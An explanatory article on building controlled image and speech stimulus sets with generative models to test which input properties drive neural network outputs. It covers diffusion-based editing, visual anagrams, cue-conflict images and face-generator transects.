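# Generated stimulus sets for controlled testing of neural networks

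## Controlled stimulus sets and the generative models that make them

A controlled stimulus set is a collection of images or sound clips in which one chosen property varies while everything else that might matter stays fixed or balances out. Researchers test neural networks on these sets to learn which properties of an input affect the output. Experimental psychologists have built such sets for human observers since the nineteenth century, mostly by drawing them. Researchers can now build realistic sets using image and speech generators, which turn a line of text into a photograph or a spoken sentence.

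Controlled stimulus sets address a problem that appears in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports how Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, labelled three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another the closest label was "mammal". The background may have caused these errors. Cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can do well in training by treating grass as evidence of a cow. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes the same problem in a model that learned from cows on grass and camels on sand, and then misclassifies a cow on sand.

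Found photographs, taken for another purpose, cannot confirm this guess. Beach and pasture photographs also differ in glare, in the camera used, and often in how far away the animal stands. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a network recognises 90% of nearby cows and 40% of distant ones, whatever the background. If the cow is close up in 80% of the pasture photographs but only 20% of the beach photographs, the network will score 80% on pastures and 50% on beaches. The 30-point gap is due entirely to distance. Collecting more photographs of the same sort would only measure this misleading gap more precisely.

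Even unusually orderly found images can leave the cause of a classifier's errors unclear. Beery and colleagues' main experiment used images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 fixed sites. Their classifier misclassified 19.06% of the animals at sites it had seen in training and 41.04% at new sites. When they cropped each image to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap between the rates shrank by about half, which suggests that background mattered. But the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at old ones, so something else about the new sites may have mattered too. The sites differed in camera type, camera angle and flash as well as in vegetation.

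A *stimulus* is one input, such as an image or a sound clip, that the experimenter shows to a network to observe its response, and the *tested network* is the network under study. The *target property* is the property the experimenter means to vary, here the background. A *nuisance property* is any other property that could affect the response, such as the cow's distance, and the experimenter has to hold it fixed, balance it or randomise it. A nuisance property that changes together with the target property, as distance does in the invented example, is a *confound*, because the experimenter can't separate the two effects. A *matched pair* consists of two stimuli meant to differ only in the target property, such as the same cow in the same pose and at the same size, once on grass and once on sand. If the network's answer changes reliably within many such pairs, the background is the cause.

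Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, built something close to this by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The set has eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Each cut-out appears at the same size once over each kind of background and once over flat grey. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on airplanes was 51.3 percentage points lower over buildings than over grey, but only 4.2 points lower over clouds. Accuracy on dogs never fell by more than 2.1 points on any background. The set has no cows, but accuracy on horses fell by 8.6 points over sea and 9.0 over grass. This doesn't settle the cow example, since open sea is not a beach and the classifiers differ from the 2018 service. It does show that a plausible explanation based on grass can fail for a similar animal when only the background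 changes.

Li checked for side effects of pasting by pasting each object back onto its original surroundings, and excluded from later tests any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Li then chose the assignment of objects to backgrounds that was hardest for one half of 40 classifiers and tested it on the other half with new photographs. The 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check scored 43.7% on this assignment, compared with 50.3% on random assignments of the same objects and backgrounds. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on sea accounted for most of the drop.

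### Four sources of stimuli

A cut-out over a new background combines two existing photographs. Most stimuli come more directly from one of four sources, which differ in how much the experimenter decides.

| Source | What the experimenter sets | What else varies |
|---|---|---|
| Found photographs and recordings | Which items to include | Everything, with whatever correlations the world and the photographer supplied |
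| Drawings, by hand or by program | Every line, shape and shade | Only what the program randomises |
| Renderings of 3D models | Object, pose, surface, light, camera | Only what the modeller built |
| Output of a generator | The prompt, the random starting point, sometimes a mask or a sample | Whatever the generator fills in |

*MindSet: Vision* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) is a large program-made collection of 30 image datasets, each recreating a psychological finding about human vision. It includes most of the code that draws the images. A plain-text file sets the image size, background colour, number of samples and parameters specific to each experiment. The program then produces the images, typically around 5,000 per condition, and a table of each image's exact parameters. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, people see a circle as larger when small circles surround it than when large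 ones do. The program can keep the central circle identical to the pixel and change only the surrounding circles.

Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the experiments. Most of the networks overestimated the lower of two equal arcs in the Jastrow illusion, as people do, though some did so by ten times the arc's actual size. The networks consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line, and gave mixed results on the Ebbinghaus circles. Stimuli controlled this closely are less realistic. Networks mostly learn from photographs, so a failure on a dotted line drawing may come from the unfamiliar style as much as from the property under test.

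3D rendering recovers some realism while keeping exact parameters, so an experimenter can turn the camera by ten degrees without moving the lamp. But someone must first model every object and scene. *A spatiotemporal style transfer algorithm for dynamic visual stimulus generation* notes that such computer-graphics methods often lack flexibility and depart from the statistics of natural scenes, so the results can look artificial.

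Here, a *generator* is a generative model that produces the stimuli. It can make a photorealistic beach from one sentence, but the sentence leaves most of the beach unspecified. In *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a language model writes prompts for three kinds of image: those that show a target concept, such as a human face; counterfactuals meant to separate the concept from things that usually accompany it; and negatives without the concept. A text-to-image model produces the pictures, and a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text together) checks whether the concept is present in each. This is a *manipulation check*, a separate test that the stimuli have the property they were generated to have. A generator needs this check much more than a program that draws circles does. The images then go to a network that predicts human brain responses.

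Generators can also edit real images. *ObjectCompose* (2024) keeps the object from a photograph and uses a text-to-image model to redraw the background, guided by the object's outline and a text description.

### How a text-to-image generator works

Most of the image generators in this field are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a pair of processes. The first gradually turns an image into noise and needs no learning. A neural network learns the second, which turns noise into an image.

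Training goes roughly as follows. The program takes a real image $z_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two. In the notation of Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon .$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of image and noise, from an almost clean image near 1 to almost pure noise near 0. The network receives the mixture $z_t$, the step $t$ and the image's caption, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise over many images and all noise levels.

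To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in the image, removes some of it, and repeats. Large structures form in the early steps and fine detail in the later ones. The text prompt influences every step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, used cross-attention for this. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and each location in the developing image receives a weighted mixture of them, with weights that depend on what that location currently contains. The word "cow" can therefore have a large weight in one region and "beach" in another. But a word's influence isn't confined to its region, so replacing "pasture" with "beach" can alter the prediction everywhere, including where the cow is. *Entanglement* is a generator's tendency to change other properties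 when the prompt is edited to change one, and much of the work of isolating a property is preventing this.

A further device strengthens the influence of the prompt. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the formula for classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt $y$ and with an empty prompt:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon(x_t \mid y) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)\bigr).$$

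With a guidance scale of $s = 1$, the result is the prediction with the prompt. A larger $s$ exaggerates whatever the prompt changed, so both halves of a matched pair should use the same $s$.

Rombach and colleagues also moved the whole procedure from pixels into a *latent space*. An encoder network compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers that keeps what the eye would notice, and a decoder turns the grid back into an image. With a reduction factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Denoising the grid instead of the pixels saves a great deal of computation. *A-STAR* (2023) describes the resulting procedure: encode the prompt, draw a random latent, denoise it in a fixed number of steps, and decode it.

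The random draw depends on a *seed*, the integer from which a computer's fixed procedure generates its "random" numbers. Using the same seed, prompt, settings and software reproduces the same image, while changing only the seed gives a different image of the same description. Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion*, used this to build stimuli for experiments on human perception and memory. They wrote 108 prompts, each for one object in a scene, and generated 60 images per prompt. For each prompt they picked two similar images and produced 200 more by moving in small steps between the noise latents of those two. Because the prompt stayed the same, the images changed gradually in appearance but still showed the same kind of scene, such as a fish on a reef. They kept ten images per scene, then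 refined their order using judgements from 1,113 participants.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a variant called flow matching. *CLaW* (2026), a paper on watermarking, explains that the network in these systems learns a velocity, the direction in which to push a noisy latent towards an image, commonly along a straight line. Little changes for the experimenter, because the process still begins with random noise, the prompt still steers it, and a decoder still produces the picture.

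Editing starts from an existing image instead. One approach adds some noise to the image and denoises it under a new prompt, which preserves the coarse layout. Another, inpainting, regenerates only the region under a mask. Zang and colleagues survey systems that take a plain instruction. Among the operations they list is background change, which they define as altering the background while precisely preserving the subject in front. This produces a matched pair for the cow if the editor leaves the cow unchanged. A latent-space editor may not, because encoding and decoding can slightly alter pixels outside the mask, which is a reason to copy the original pixels back afterwards.

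### How speech generators and voice cloning work

*Text-to-speech* (TTS) systems synthesise speech from written text. In a common design, software first converts the spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of the language. A network then uses them to predict a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy at each frequency every few milliseconds. This step also determines timing, stress and melody. A second network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. It can do this by diffusion, which starts with noise and removes it step by step. *Generative Models* (2026) lists WaveGrad, a speech synthesiser that works this way, alongside diffusion-based image generators. Many newer systems do not use a spectrogram. They represent sound as a sequence of discrete codes and predict the codes one after another, much as a language model predicts words.

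*Voice cloning* is TTS that imitates a given speaker from a sample. Some systems condense the sample into a speaker embedding, a short list of numbers that the synthesiser receives along with the text. Systems that predict codes can use the sample itself as the opening of the sequence and continue it with new words in the same voice. Either way, the experimenter can change the voice while keeping the text, or change the text while keeping the voice. The separation is imperfect because the clone may also reproduce the sample's room echo, microphone hiss and speaking pace. Many systems also draw random numbers, so two runs on the same text can differ in rhythm.

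Generated speech can sound natural and still fail to produce the effect it was made to test. *Beyond traditional stimuli* describes an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues, who used a text-to-speech tool and ChatGPT to make spoken and written sentences for studies of human language processing. People rated the sentences as equal to or better than ones written by experienced researchers, but the sentences did not consistently reproduce the well-known effects the studies were meant to elicit.

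### Recording the response

The simplest output to record from a tested network is its answer, such as an image classifier's label, a vision-language or audio language model's reply, or a speech recogniser's transcript. The answers across a whole set give an error rate for each value of the target property. For transcripts, the usual measure is the *word error rate* (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. Three such errors in a twelve-word sentence give a WER of 25%. With matched pairs, the experimenter can also count how often the answer changes within a pair and in which direction.

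Many experimenters record the network's output probabilities as well as its answer, because its confidence can drop while the answer stays the same. Others record internal activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute on the way to the output. Biscione and colleagues offer two ways to use these activations. The first compares the activation patterns that two images evoke, which works even for shapes the network has no label for. The second trains a small additional network, a decoder, to read a property such as the size of a circle from the activations of one layer. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, they train the decoder on scrambled arrangements that produce no illusion, then test whether its estimates shift on the illusion itself.

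*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) explains a classifier's answers through an intermediate quantity, reconstruction error. A diffusion classifier prompts a diffusion model with class names and picks the one that lets the model reconstruct the image with the least error, summed over all pixels. Maps of that error showed that it was concentrated in the background, which takes up much of the picture. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier reached 81.30% accuracy, below its score on the unaltered images, while OpenCLIP, a conventional model, matched its unaltered score at 97.14%.

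### Related kinds of data

Several other kinds of data resemble controlled stimulus sets but serve different purposes. Synthetic training data often comes from the same generators, but developers use it to improve a network and judge it by how well the network later performs. The before-and-after images that Zang and colleagues describe look just like matched pairs, but developers use them to train image editors. A few per cent of flawed items may do little harm in such training data, whereas a flaw that correlates with the target property in a test set is a confound.

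An ordinary benchmark samples inputs to score and rank networks. Biscione and colleagues call most comparisons between networks and human vision observational in this sense, and they object that a high score does not show why a network did well. They cite work by Malhotra and Bowers on Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. The networks' predictions for two visual areas depended largely on the image backgrounds.

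Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has optimised to make a particular network err, often by changes too small to see. The optimisation follows whatever direction raises the error, and that direction need not correspond to any property with a name. *Controversial stimuli* extend the idea to two networks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, wanted to know which of several networks judges images most like people do, and ordinary test images were little help because good networks mostly agree on them. So they searched for images on which two networks, A and B, disagree. For an image $x$ that A should call class $a$ and B should call class $b$, the score is

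$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a),\; 1-p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1-p_B(a)\,\},$$

where $p_A(a)$ is the probability that A assigns to the presence of class $a$. Suppose A gives 0.9 to "seven" and 0.05 to "three", while B gives 0.8 to "three" and 0.1 to "seven". The score is the smallest of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. Starting from random noise, the procedure adjusts the pixels step by step to raise this score, and the team treated images at 0.75 or more as sufficiently controversial.

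Human observers then judge the same image, and because the two networks disagree about it, at least one must differ from the human judgement. In tests with handwritten digits, many images on which two conventional classifiers disagreed looked like meaningless texture to people, so neither classifier matched human judgement. The network that best predicted human judgements of the digits models how images of each digit arise. This method can rank networks by their likeness to people without anyone choosing a property to test beforehand, so it cannot by itself establish whether a particular property, such as a sandy background, caused a network to miss a cow.

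## Isolating one property in images

A picture of a cow on grass and a picture of the same cow on sand isolate the background only if the cow really does stay the same. To say this exactly, write a stimulus as

$$x = G(t, n).$$

Here $t$ is the value of the target property, $n$ stands for all the nuisance properties together, and $G$ is whatever procedure makes the image. Let $f(x)$ be the number that the experimenter records from the tested network, such as its probability for "cow". The effect of changing the target from $t_0$ to $t_1$ is then

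$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[f(G(t_1, n)) - f(G(t_0, n))\bigr],$$

the difference within a matched pair, averaged over the nuisance properties. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. The same $n$ appears in both terms, and a set of pairs isolates the target property to the extent that this is true of the actual images.

Effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Suppose sand lowers the network's confidence by 0.3 for distant cows and raises it by 0.3 for nearby ones. A set with equal numbers of both gives $\Delta = 0$, although the background changes the network's confidence in every pair. The individual differences are therefore worth examining too.

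A text-to-image generator has no separate controls for $t$ and $n$, and because of entanglement, replacing "grass" with "sand" may also shrink the cow. If the nuisance properties drift from $n_0$ to $n_1$ in this way, the measured difference has two parts:

$$f(G(t_1,n_1)) - f(G(t_0,n_0)) = \bigl[f(G(t_1,n_0)) - f(G(t_0,n_0))\bigr] + \bigl[f(G(t_1,n_1)) - f(G(t_1,n_0))\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and the second comes from the drift. If the cow shrinks in some pairs and grows in others, the effect of the drift will mostly average out. If it shrinks every time, its size is a confound that adding more pairs won't remove.

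Methods for making pairs differ mainly in how they keep unintended changes near zero. Rearranging the pixels of one image gives the strongest guarantee, because the pixel values stay the same. With an edited photograph, control depends on the editor, but the experimenter can compare the result with the original. Moving through a generator's latent space relies on directions estimated from data. A graded series made from one prompt fixes little beyond the type of scene.

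### The same patches in two arrangements

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made each pair of images from a single set of 16 square patches. For example, the patches show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The target property is the arrangement, and the nuisance properties are the patches' contents, such as colours, brush strokes and fine edges.

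The method comes from Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, who used a diffusion model to make pictures that turn into something else when the viewer flips, rotates or rearranges them. For a wolf and an elephant it works like this:

1. The program starts from a noisy image $x_t$ and a random rearrangement $v$ of its 16 squares.
2. The network receives the noisy image as it stands, with a prompt for a wolf, and predicts the noise in it.
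3. The program rearranges the squares of that same noisy image, and the network predicts the noise again, this time with a prompt for an elephant.
4. The program moves the squares of the second prediction back to their original places, so that both predictions refer to the same pixels.
5. It averages the two predictions, removes some of the noise, and goes back to step 2 with the slightly cleaner image.

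With $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two prompts, the combined prediction is

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\epsilon(x_t, y_1, t) + v^{-1}\bigl(\epsilon(v(x_t), y_2, t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Doshi and colleagues print a different formula, which uses the first label in both predictions and adds them without halving the sum. Both differences look like mistakes in the write-up. The accompanying text assigns the second prediction to the second label, and with the wolf's label in both, nothing would push the rearranged image towards an elephant. Geng and colleagues give each view its own prompt and average the predictions. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) also describes the original method as averaging.

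According to Geng and colleagues, a denoising network can handle an image whose squares have been shuffled because shuffling preserves the kind of input the network requires, a mixture of image and noise in known proportions, with the noise independent from pixel to pixel. The same is true of any orthogonal transformation, a family that includes flips and rotations. Latent-space generators have more trouble because each cell of the latent grid encodes a small block of pixels together with its orientation. Rotating the grid moves the blocks without turning their contents, so straight lines come out as rows of short slanted strokes. Both teams therefore used DeepFloyd IF, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

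Doshi and colleagues generated each image at 64 by 64 pixels, enlarged it to 256 by 256 with a second diffusion stage, and then cut it into a four-by-four grid and rearranged the pieces to form the second image. Because they cut the image after enlarging it, both images consist of the same patches. The two prompts conflict, and the 2026 paper on faster synthesis reports that this can produce rigid, unnatural fusions. Such a fusion can make the wolf or the elephant hard to recognise, but it can't make the patches differ between the two images.

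The match is exact for the full images but only approximate for what the tested networks received, which was a central crop of 224 by 224 pixels. The crop trims 16 pixels from each side. The patches along the edge of the wolf image are generally not the ones along the edge of the elephant image, so the crop removes different content from each.

### The Configural Shape Score

To summarise the responses, Doshi and colleagues define the Configural Shape Score as the share of pairs in which the network names *both* images correctly:

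$$\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } \hat{y}(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\bigr].$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's label for image $x$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when both labels are right and 0 otherwise. The set has 72 pairs and nine categories, all animals, so random guessing succeeds on one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. The score tests arrangement because it requires both labels to be right. A network that detects the patches but ignores their positions must give both images the same label, so it can label half of the individual images correctly and still score zero.

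The team tested 86 networks. One was a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and combines information across them. Trained on labelled photographs, it got 17 of the 72 pairs right (23.61%). SigLIP, which uses a transformer of the same design but was trained to match images to captions, got 56 right (77.78%). Yet the two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, at 76.35% and 74.96%. The best networks came close to the human participants, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds.

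Rearranging patches also creates new seams between them, and a network might use these to recognise the elephant. BagNets are a useful control because they combine evidence from small windows, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and cannot relate distant parts of an image. Their ImageNet accuracies range from 41.38% to 61.28%, but they got only one, two and four anagram pairs right. So fine detail at the seams is not enough to solve the task. However, an anagram patch is 64 pixels wide, so the control is only weak evidence about cues that span two neighbouring patches.

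A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the images imitate paintings in black on grey, and a network trained only on photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf however well it handles arrangement. The captioned web images used to train SigLIP probably include many more paintings. Doshi and colleagues also obtained SigLIP's answers by comparing each image with the category names, but obtained the ordinary transformer's by grouping its outputs for ImageNet's 1,000 labels into nine animals. Some of the 54-point gap may come from these differences. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer would help show whether it does.

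Other experiments by the same team suggest that arrangement accounts for at least part of it. They took DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels and scores 61.11%, and restricted its middle layers so that each patch could draw only on its close neighbours. The score collapsed. When they blocked the close neighbours and allowed only the distant patches, it barely changed. (These are the network's own patches, 14 pixels wide, so "distant" here begins inside a single anagram square.)

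They also compared internal activations for 60 anagram pairs, 60 pairs showing different animals made from different patches, and 60 pairs showing the same animal made from different patches. In EVA-CLIP, which also learned from captions and scores 77.78%, sharing the same patches made two images no more similar by the final layers. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network that scores 16.67%, the anagram pairs were the most similar at every layer. This is perhaps unsurprising, because convolutional networks build up their description of an image from small neighbourhoods.

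### Cue-conflict images

The older test of whether networks use shape sets it against texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced these cue-conflict images in 2019, and a typical one has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe how the set came about. A style-transfer program kept the layout of one image and gave it the small-scale visual statistics of another, producing 1,280 images from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. If a network names the shape's category $n_s$ times and the texture's category $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

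$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the network recognised either the shape or the texture. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise without any gain in shape recognition. A hypothetical network that names the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 60% has a shape bias of 0.25. If its texture recognition drops to 20% while its shape recognition stays the same, its shape bias doubles to 0.5.

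Doshi and colleagues found evidence that this happens in practice. When they removed texture from the background of the images and left the objects unchanged, shape bias rose consistently across the 86 networks. Training on restyled photographs, in which texture no longer predicts the category, greatly raised shape bias but barely raised the Configural Shape Score. Across the 86 networks, the two measures correlate at $r = 0.64$, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The Configural Shape Score also better predicted how much a network relies on an object rather than its background ($r = 0.76$, against 0.32 for shape bias).

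Under the definition above, a cue-conflict image is a single stimulus with two conflicting properties and no partner in which one of them stays fixed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the "texture" also includes colour and pieces of contour, and that it fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more area than the shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that such images measure which cue a network follows when the two conflict, which they seldom do in ordinary photographs.

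Burgert and colleagues returned to matched pairs. They suppressed one property of the photographs at a time and compared a network's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges. To suppress shape, they cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them. They also measured the side effects on 800 images. By their measures, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture and removed 20% of the shape, so it is rather imprecise. Shuffling a six-by-six grid kept the texture intact and left 18% of the shape.

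A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% after a coarse three-by-three shuffle, but only 28% after the six-by-six shuffle, where people kept 76%. The team concludes that such networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. The boundary between local shape and texture is debatable, but the small effect of the coarse shuffle fits ResNet-50's low score on the anagrams. Large-scale arrangement matters little to the network in both tests, even though they make their images in very different ways.

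Kim and colleagues instead rebuilt the stimuli, with separate images for shape and for texture. When convolutional networks could choose among all their labels, they recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% on the original cue-conflict images. The well-known ratio therefore described a small minority of answers. Part of the improvement must come from the choice of categories, since the team picked ones that people recognise easily by shape (an hourglass) or by texture (a strawberry). This makes the new scores easier to interpret, but they apply to a more selective set of objects.

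### Editing a photograph

Anagrams can vary only arrangement. To vary something else, such as the weather or the furniture, an experimenter can alter one thing in a real photograph. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates this. A captioning network describes the photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from photograph to sculpture). Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption.

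Most of the method is designed to keep the rest of the picture in place. The program first runs the diffusion process backwards to find noise from which the model would produce the original photograph. This recovery is imperfect, so the program adjusts the model's numerical representation of the empty prompt, step by step, until the reconstruction matches the photograph. It then denoises again with the edited caption, but for part of the process it reuses the attention patterns from the original image, which largely determine where things appear.

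The share of steps that reuse them controls how similar the two images in a matched pair are. A high share preserves the layout but may block the edit, while a low share allows large edits, such as a new background, but also lets other parts of the image change. The program tries several values and uses CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space, to keep results in which the image has changed in roughly the same direction as the caption.

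Prabhu and colleagues included a good control by reconstructing each photograph with its caption unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of four networks on 15 ImageNet categories.

| Tested network | Original photographs | Reconstructed, no edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 85.42% | 85.42% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt (newer convolutional network) | 85.42% | 85.24% | 81.18% |
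| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% |

Reconstruction alone barely lowers accuracy, so encoding and decoding don't explain the drops. Unwanted changes introduced by the edits still could. In a study with 15 raters and 50 edited images, the original label was still plausible for 95% of the images. If the other 5% no longer showed the labelled object, a network with 80% accuracy would lose about four points from that alone, and ResNet-50 lost 5.8. Prabhu and colleagues argue that such failures are too rare to matter much, but even rare failures could account for much of a drop this small, so the size of the true effect is less certain than the table suggests.

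The team also ranked the kinds of edit by how much they changed a network's confidence in the right label, and background edits came first. This measure uses the absolute change, so rises and falls can't cancel, and any accidental alteration adds to it. Background edits redraw more of the picture than most others, which may explain some of their lead.

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) aims to keep the *distribution* of nuisance properties fixed, rather than each image. A classifier recognised the plate in only 2% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from the plain prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", but the grass may not explain all of the failures. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and the generated plates were almost always empty.

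To correct this, the team used a technique called Textual Inversion to teach the generator a new word for each ImageNet category. It keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for a vector that, used in place of a word in the prompt, best helps the generator denoise the category's training images. The new word for "plate" therefore includes the food, camera angle and style of plate that are usual in those images. With this word, accuracy was 90% for plates in general, 75% for plates on grass and 6% for empty plates. The missing food had caused nearly all of the apparent effect of grass.

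The comparison between 90% and 75% still doesn't use matched pairs. The plates on grass are different plates from those in the baseline, so the comparison works only if the two groups are alike on average. This is a weaker guarantee than LANCE aims for, but small mismatches do less harm because the images don't have to agree in every detail. The learned word can still affect the image differently when the prompt also includes "in the grass".

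Newer editors, such as the instruction-based ones that Zang and colleagues survey, need neither a caption nor a recovered noise image. They still offer the same kind of guarantee as earlier editors, because a network redraws the picture. Li's cut-outs offer a firmer guarantee, since every version contains the object's own pixels.

### Moving through a face generator

Some properties are hard to specify as an edit but vary smoothly inside an image generator. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses this smooth variation to reexamine a well-known finding. On the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of politicians from Scandinavia and Africa, programs that classify faces as male or female made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. But almost none of the light-skinned women there have short hair, so hair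 length is confounded with skin colour.

The team used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. This older kind of generator turns a list of numbers into a face in a single pass. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate them for perceived gender, age, skin tone, hair length and other attributes. For each attribute $j$, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the rating from the generator's internal numbers. The coefficients form a vector $\mathbf{n}_j$, and moving the internal numbers along this vector changes the attribute.

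Moving an image along one attribute's vector usually changes other attributes as well. Shortening the hair in this way made faces look more masculine, because the hair and gender vectors point in partly the same direction. To avoid this, the experimenter can move along a vector that is perpendicular to the vectors of all the other attributes. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the hair vector is $(1, 0)$ and the gender vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A step of length 1 along the hair vector changes the hair rating by 1 and the gender rating by 0.6. A step of the same length along $(0.8, -0.6)$ changes the hair rating by slightly less, 0.8, and the gender rating by $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$.

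This protects only the attributes that people rated, and only as far as a linear formula describes them. The team therefore had people rate every finished image and used these ratings in place of the intended values. The images came in 1,000 grids, called transects, each with eight versions of a face that combine two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. Removing unrealistic and ambiguous faces left 5,713 of the 8,000 images. Some grids were then incomplete, so the team compared groups of faces and used regression to adjust for the remaining differences.

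Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers that they had trained themselves, and both showed the familiar pattern on the politicians' portraits. On the transects, skin tone had a negligible effect, while facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all mattered. Both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, which supports the suspicion about hair in the portraits. However, the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and nobody had rated the images for earrings. If the classifiers use earrings as a cue for women, the added earrings made dark-skinned women easier to classify, which could hide an effect of skin tone.

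### Graded series

All these methods compare a few values of the target property. A graded series has many, so an experimenter can find the value at which a network's answer changes. Pettini and colleagues made such a series by interpolating between two noise latents.

They moved between noise samples along an arc rather than a straight line because a diffusion model is trained on noise with a particular variance, which also limits visual anagrams. Halfway along a straight line between two independent samples, each value is the average of two random numbers, so its variance is half what it should be. Moving along an arc, called spherical interpolation, keeps the variance roughly constant.

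Equal steps in the noise do not produce equal steps in appearance. The team first spaced the images roughly evenly with LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network's activations to estimate how different two images look. They then showed people three images at a time and asked which of two was more like the third. Scaling algorithms turned these choices into positions along a line. In a later experiment, 240 people saw an image and, eight seconds later, had to choose between it and a similar one. The distance between the two images along the series predicted how often people confused them.

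The scale is therefore meaningful for human perception, unlike most steps in a latent space, but it doesn't isolate a property that anyone could name. In the series of a fish on a reef, the fish's colour, its pose and the coral behind it may all change together from one image to the next. If a tested network stops recognising the fish at step seven, the series shows how large a visible change it took, but not which part of the change was responsible. There is also no reason to expect steps that are equal for people to be equal for a network.

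### Can perceived gender change while everything else stays fixed?

The definition assumes that $t$ and $n$ can vary separately. A patch's position and contents can, but perceived gender and perceived age cannot be separated from a face's visible features. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that a generated face has no gender of its own, since there is no person behind it. They measure how an onlooker would describe the face, based on the jaw, brows, hair, beard, makeup and perhaps clothing. If "everything else" includes all the visible features, holding it fixed also fixes the description, so perceived gender cannot be changed on its own.

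A workable version of the question needs a list of the features that may change along with the target, such as the jaw and brows, and a list of those that must not, such as the pose, lighting, clothing and hair. $G(t, n)$ then makes sense again and $\Delta$ has a definite value. Different lists give different values, so no single value is *the* effect of gender.

This problem affects the regression on the transects, which includes beard and makeup as separate variables. Its figure for gender therefore compares faces that differ in perceived gender but have the same amount of beard and makeup. Someone who wants to know how a classifier treats men and women as they commonly appear would let both vary. The team warns that a regression should leave out any attribute that the target influences, because that attribute will absorb part of the target's effect. Whether makeup is such an attribute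 depends on which of these two comparisons one wants to make.

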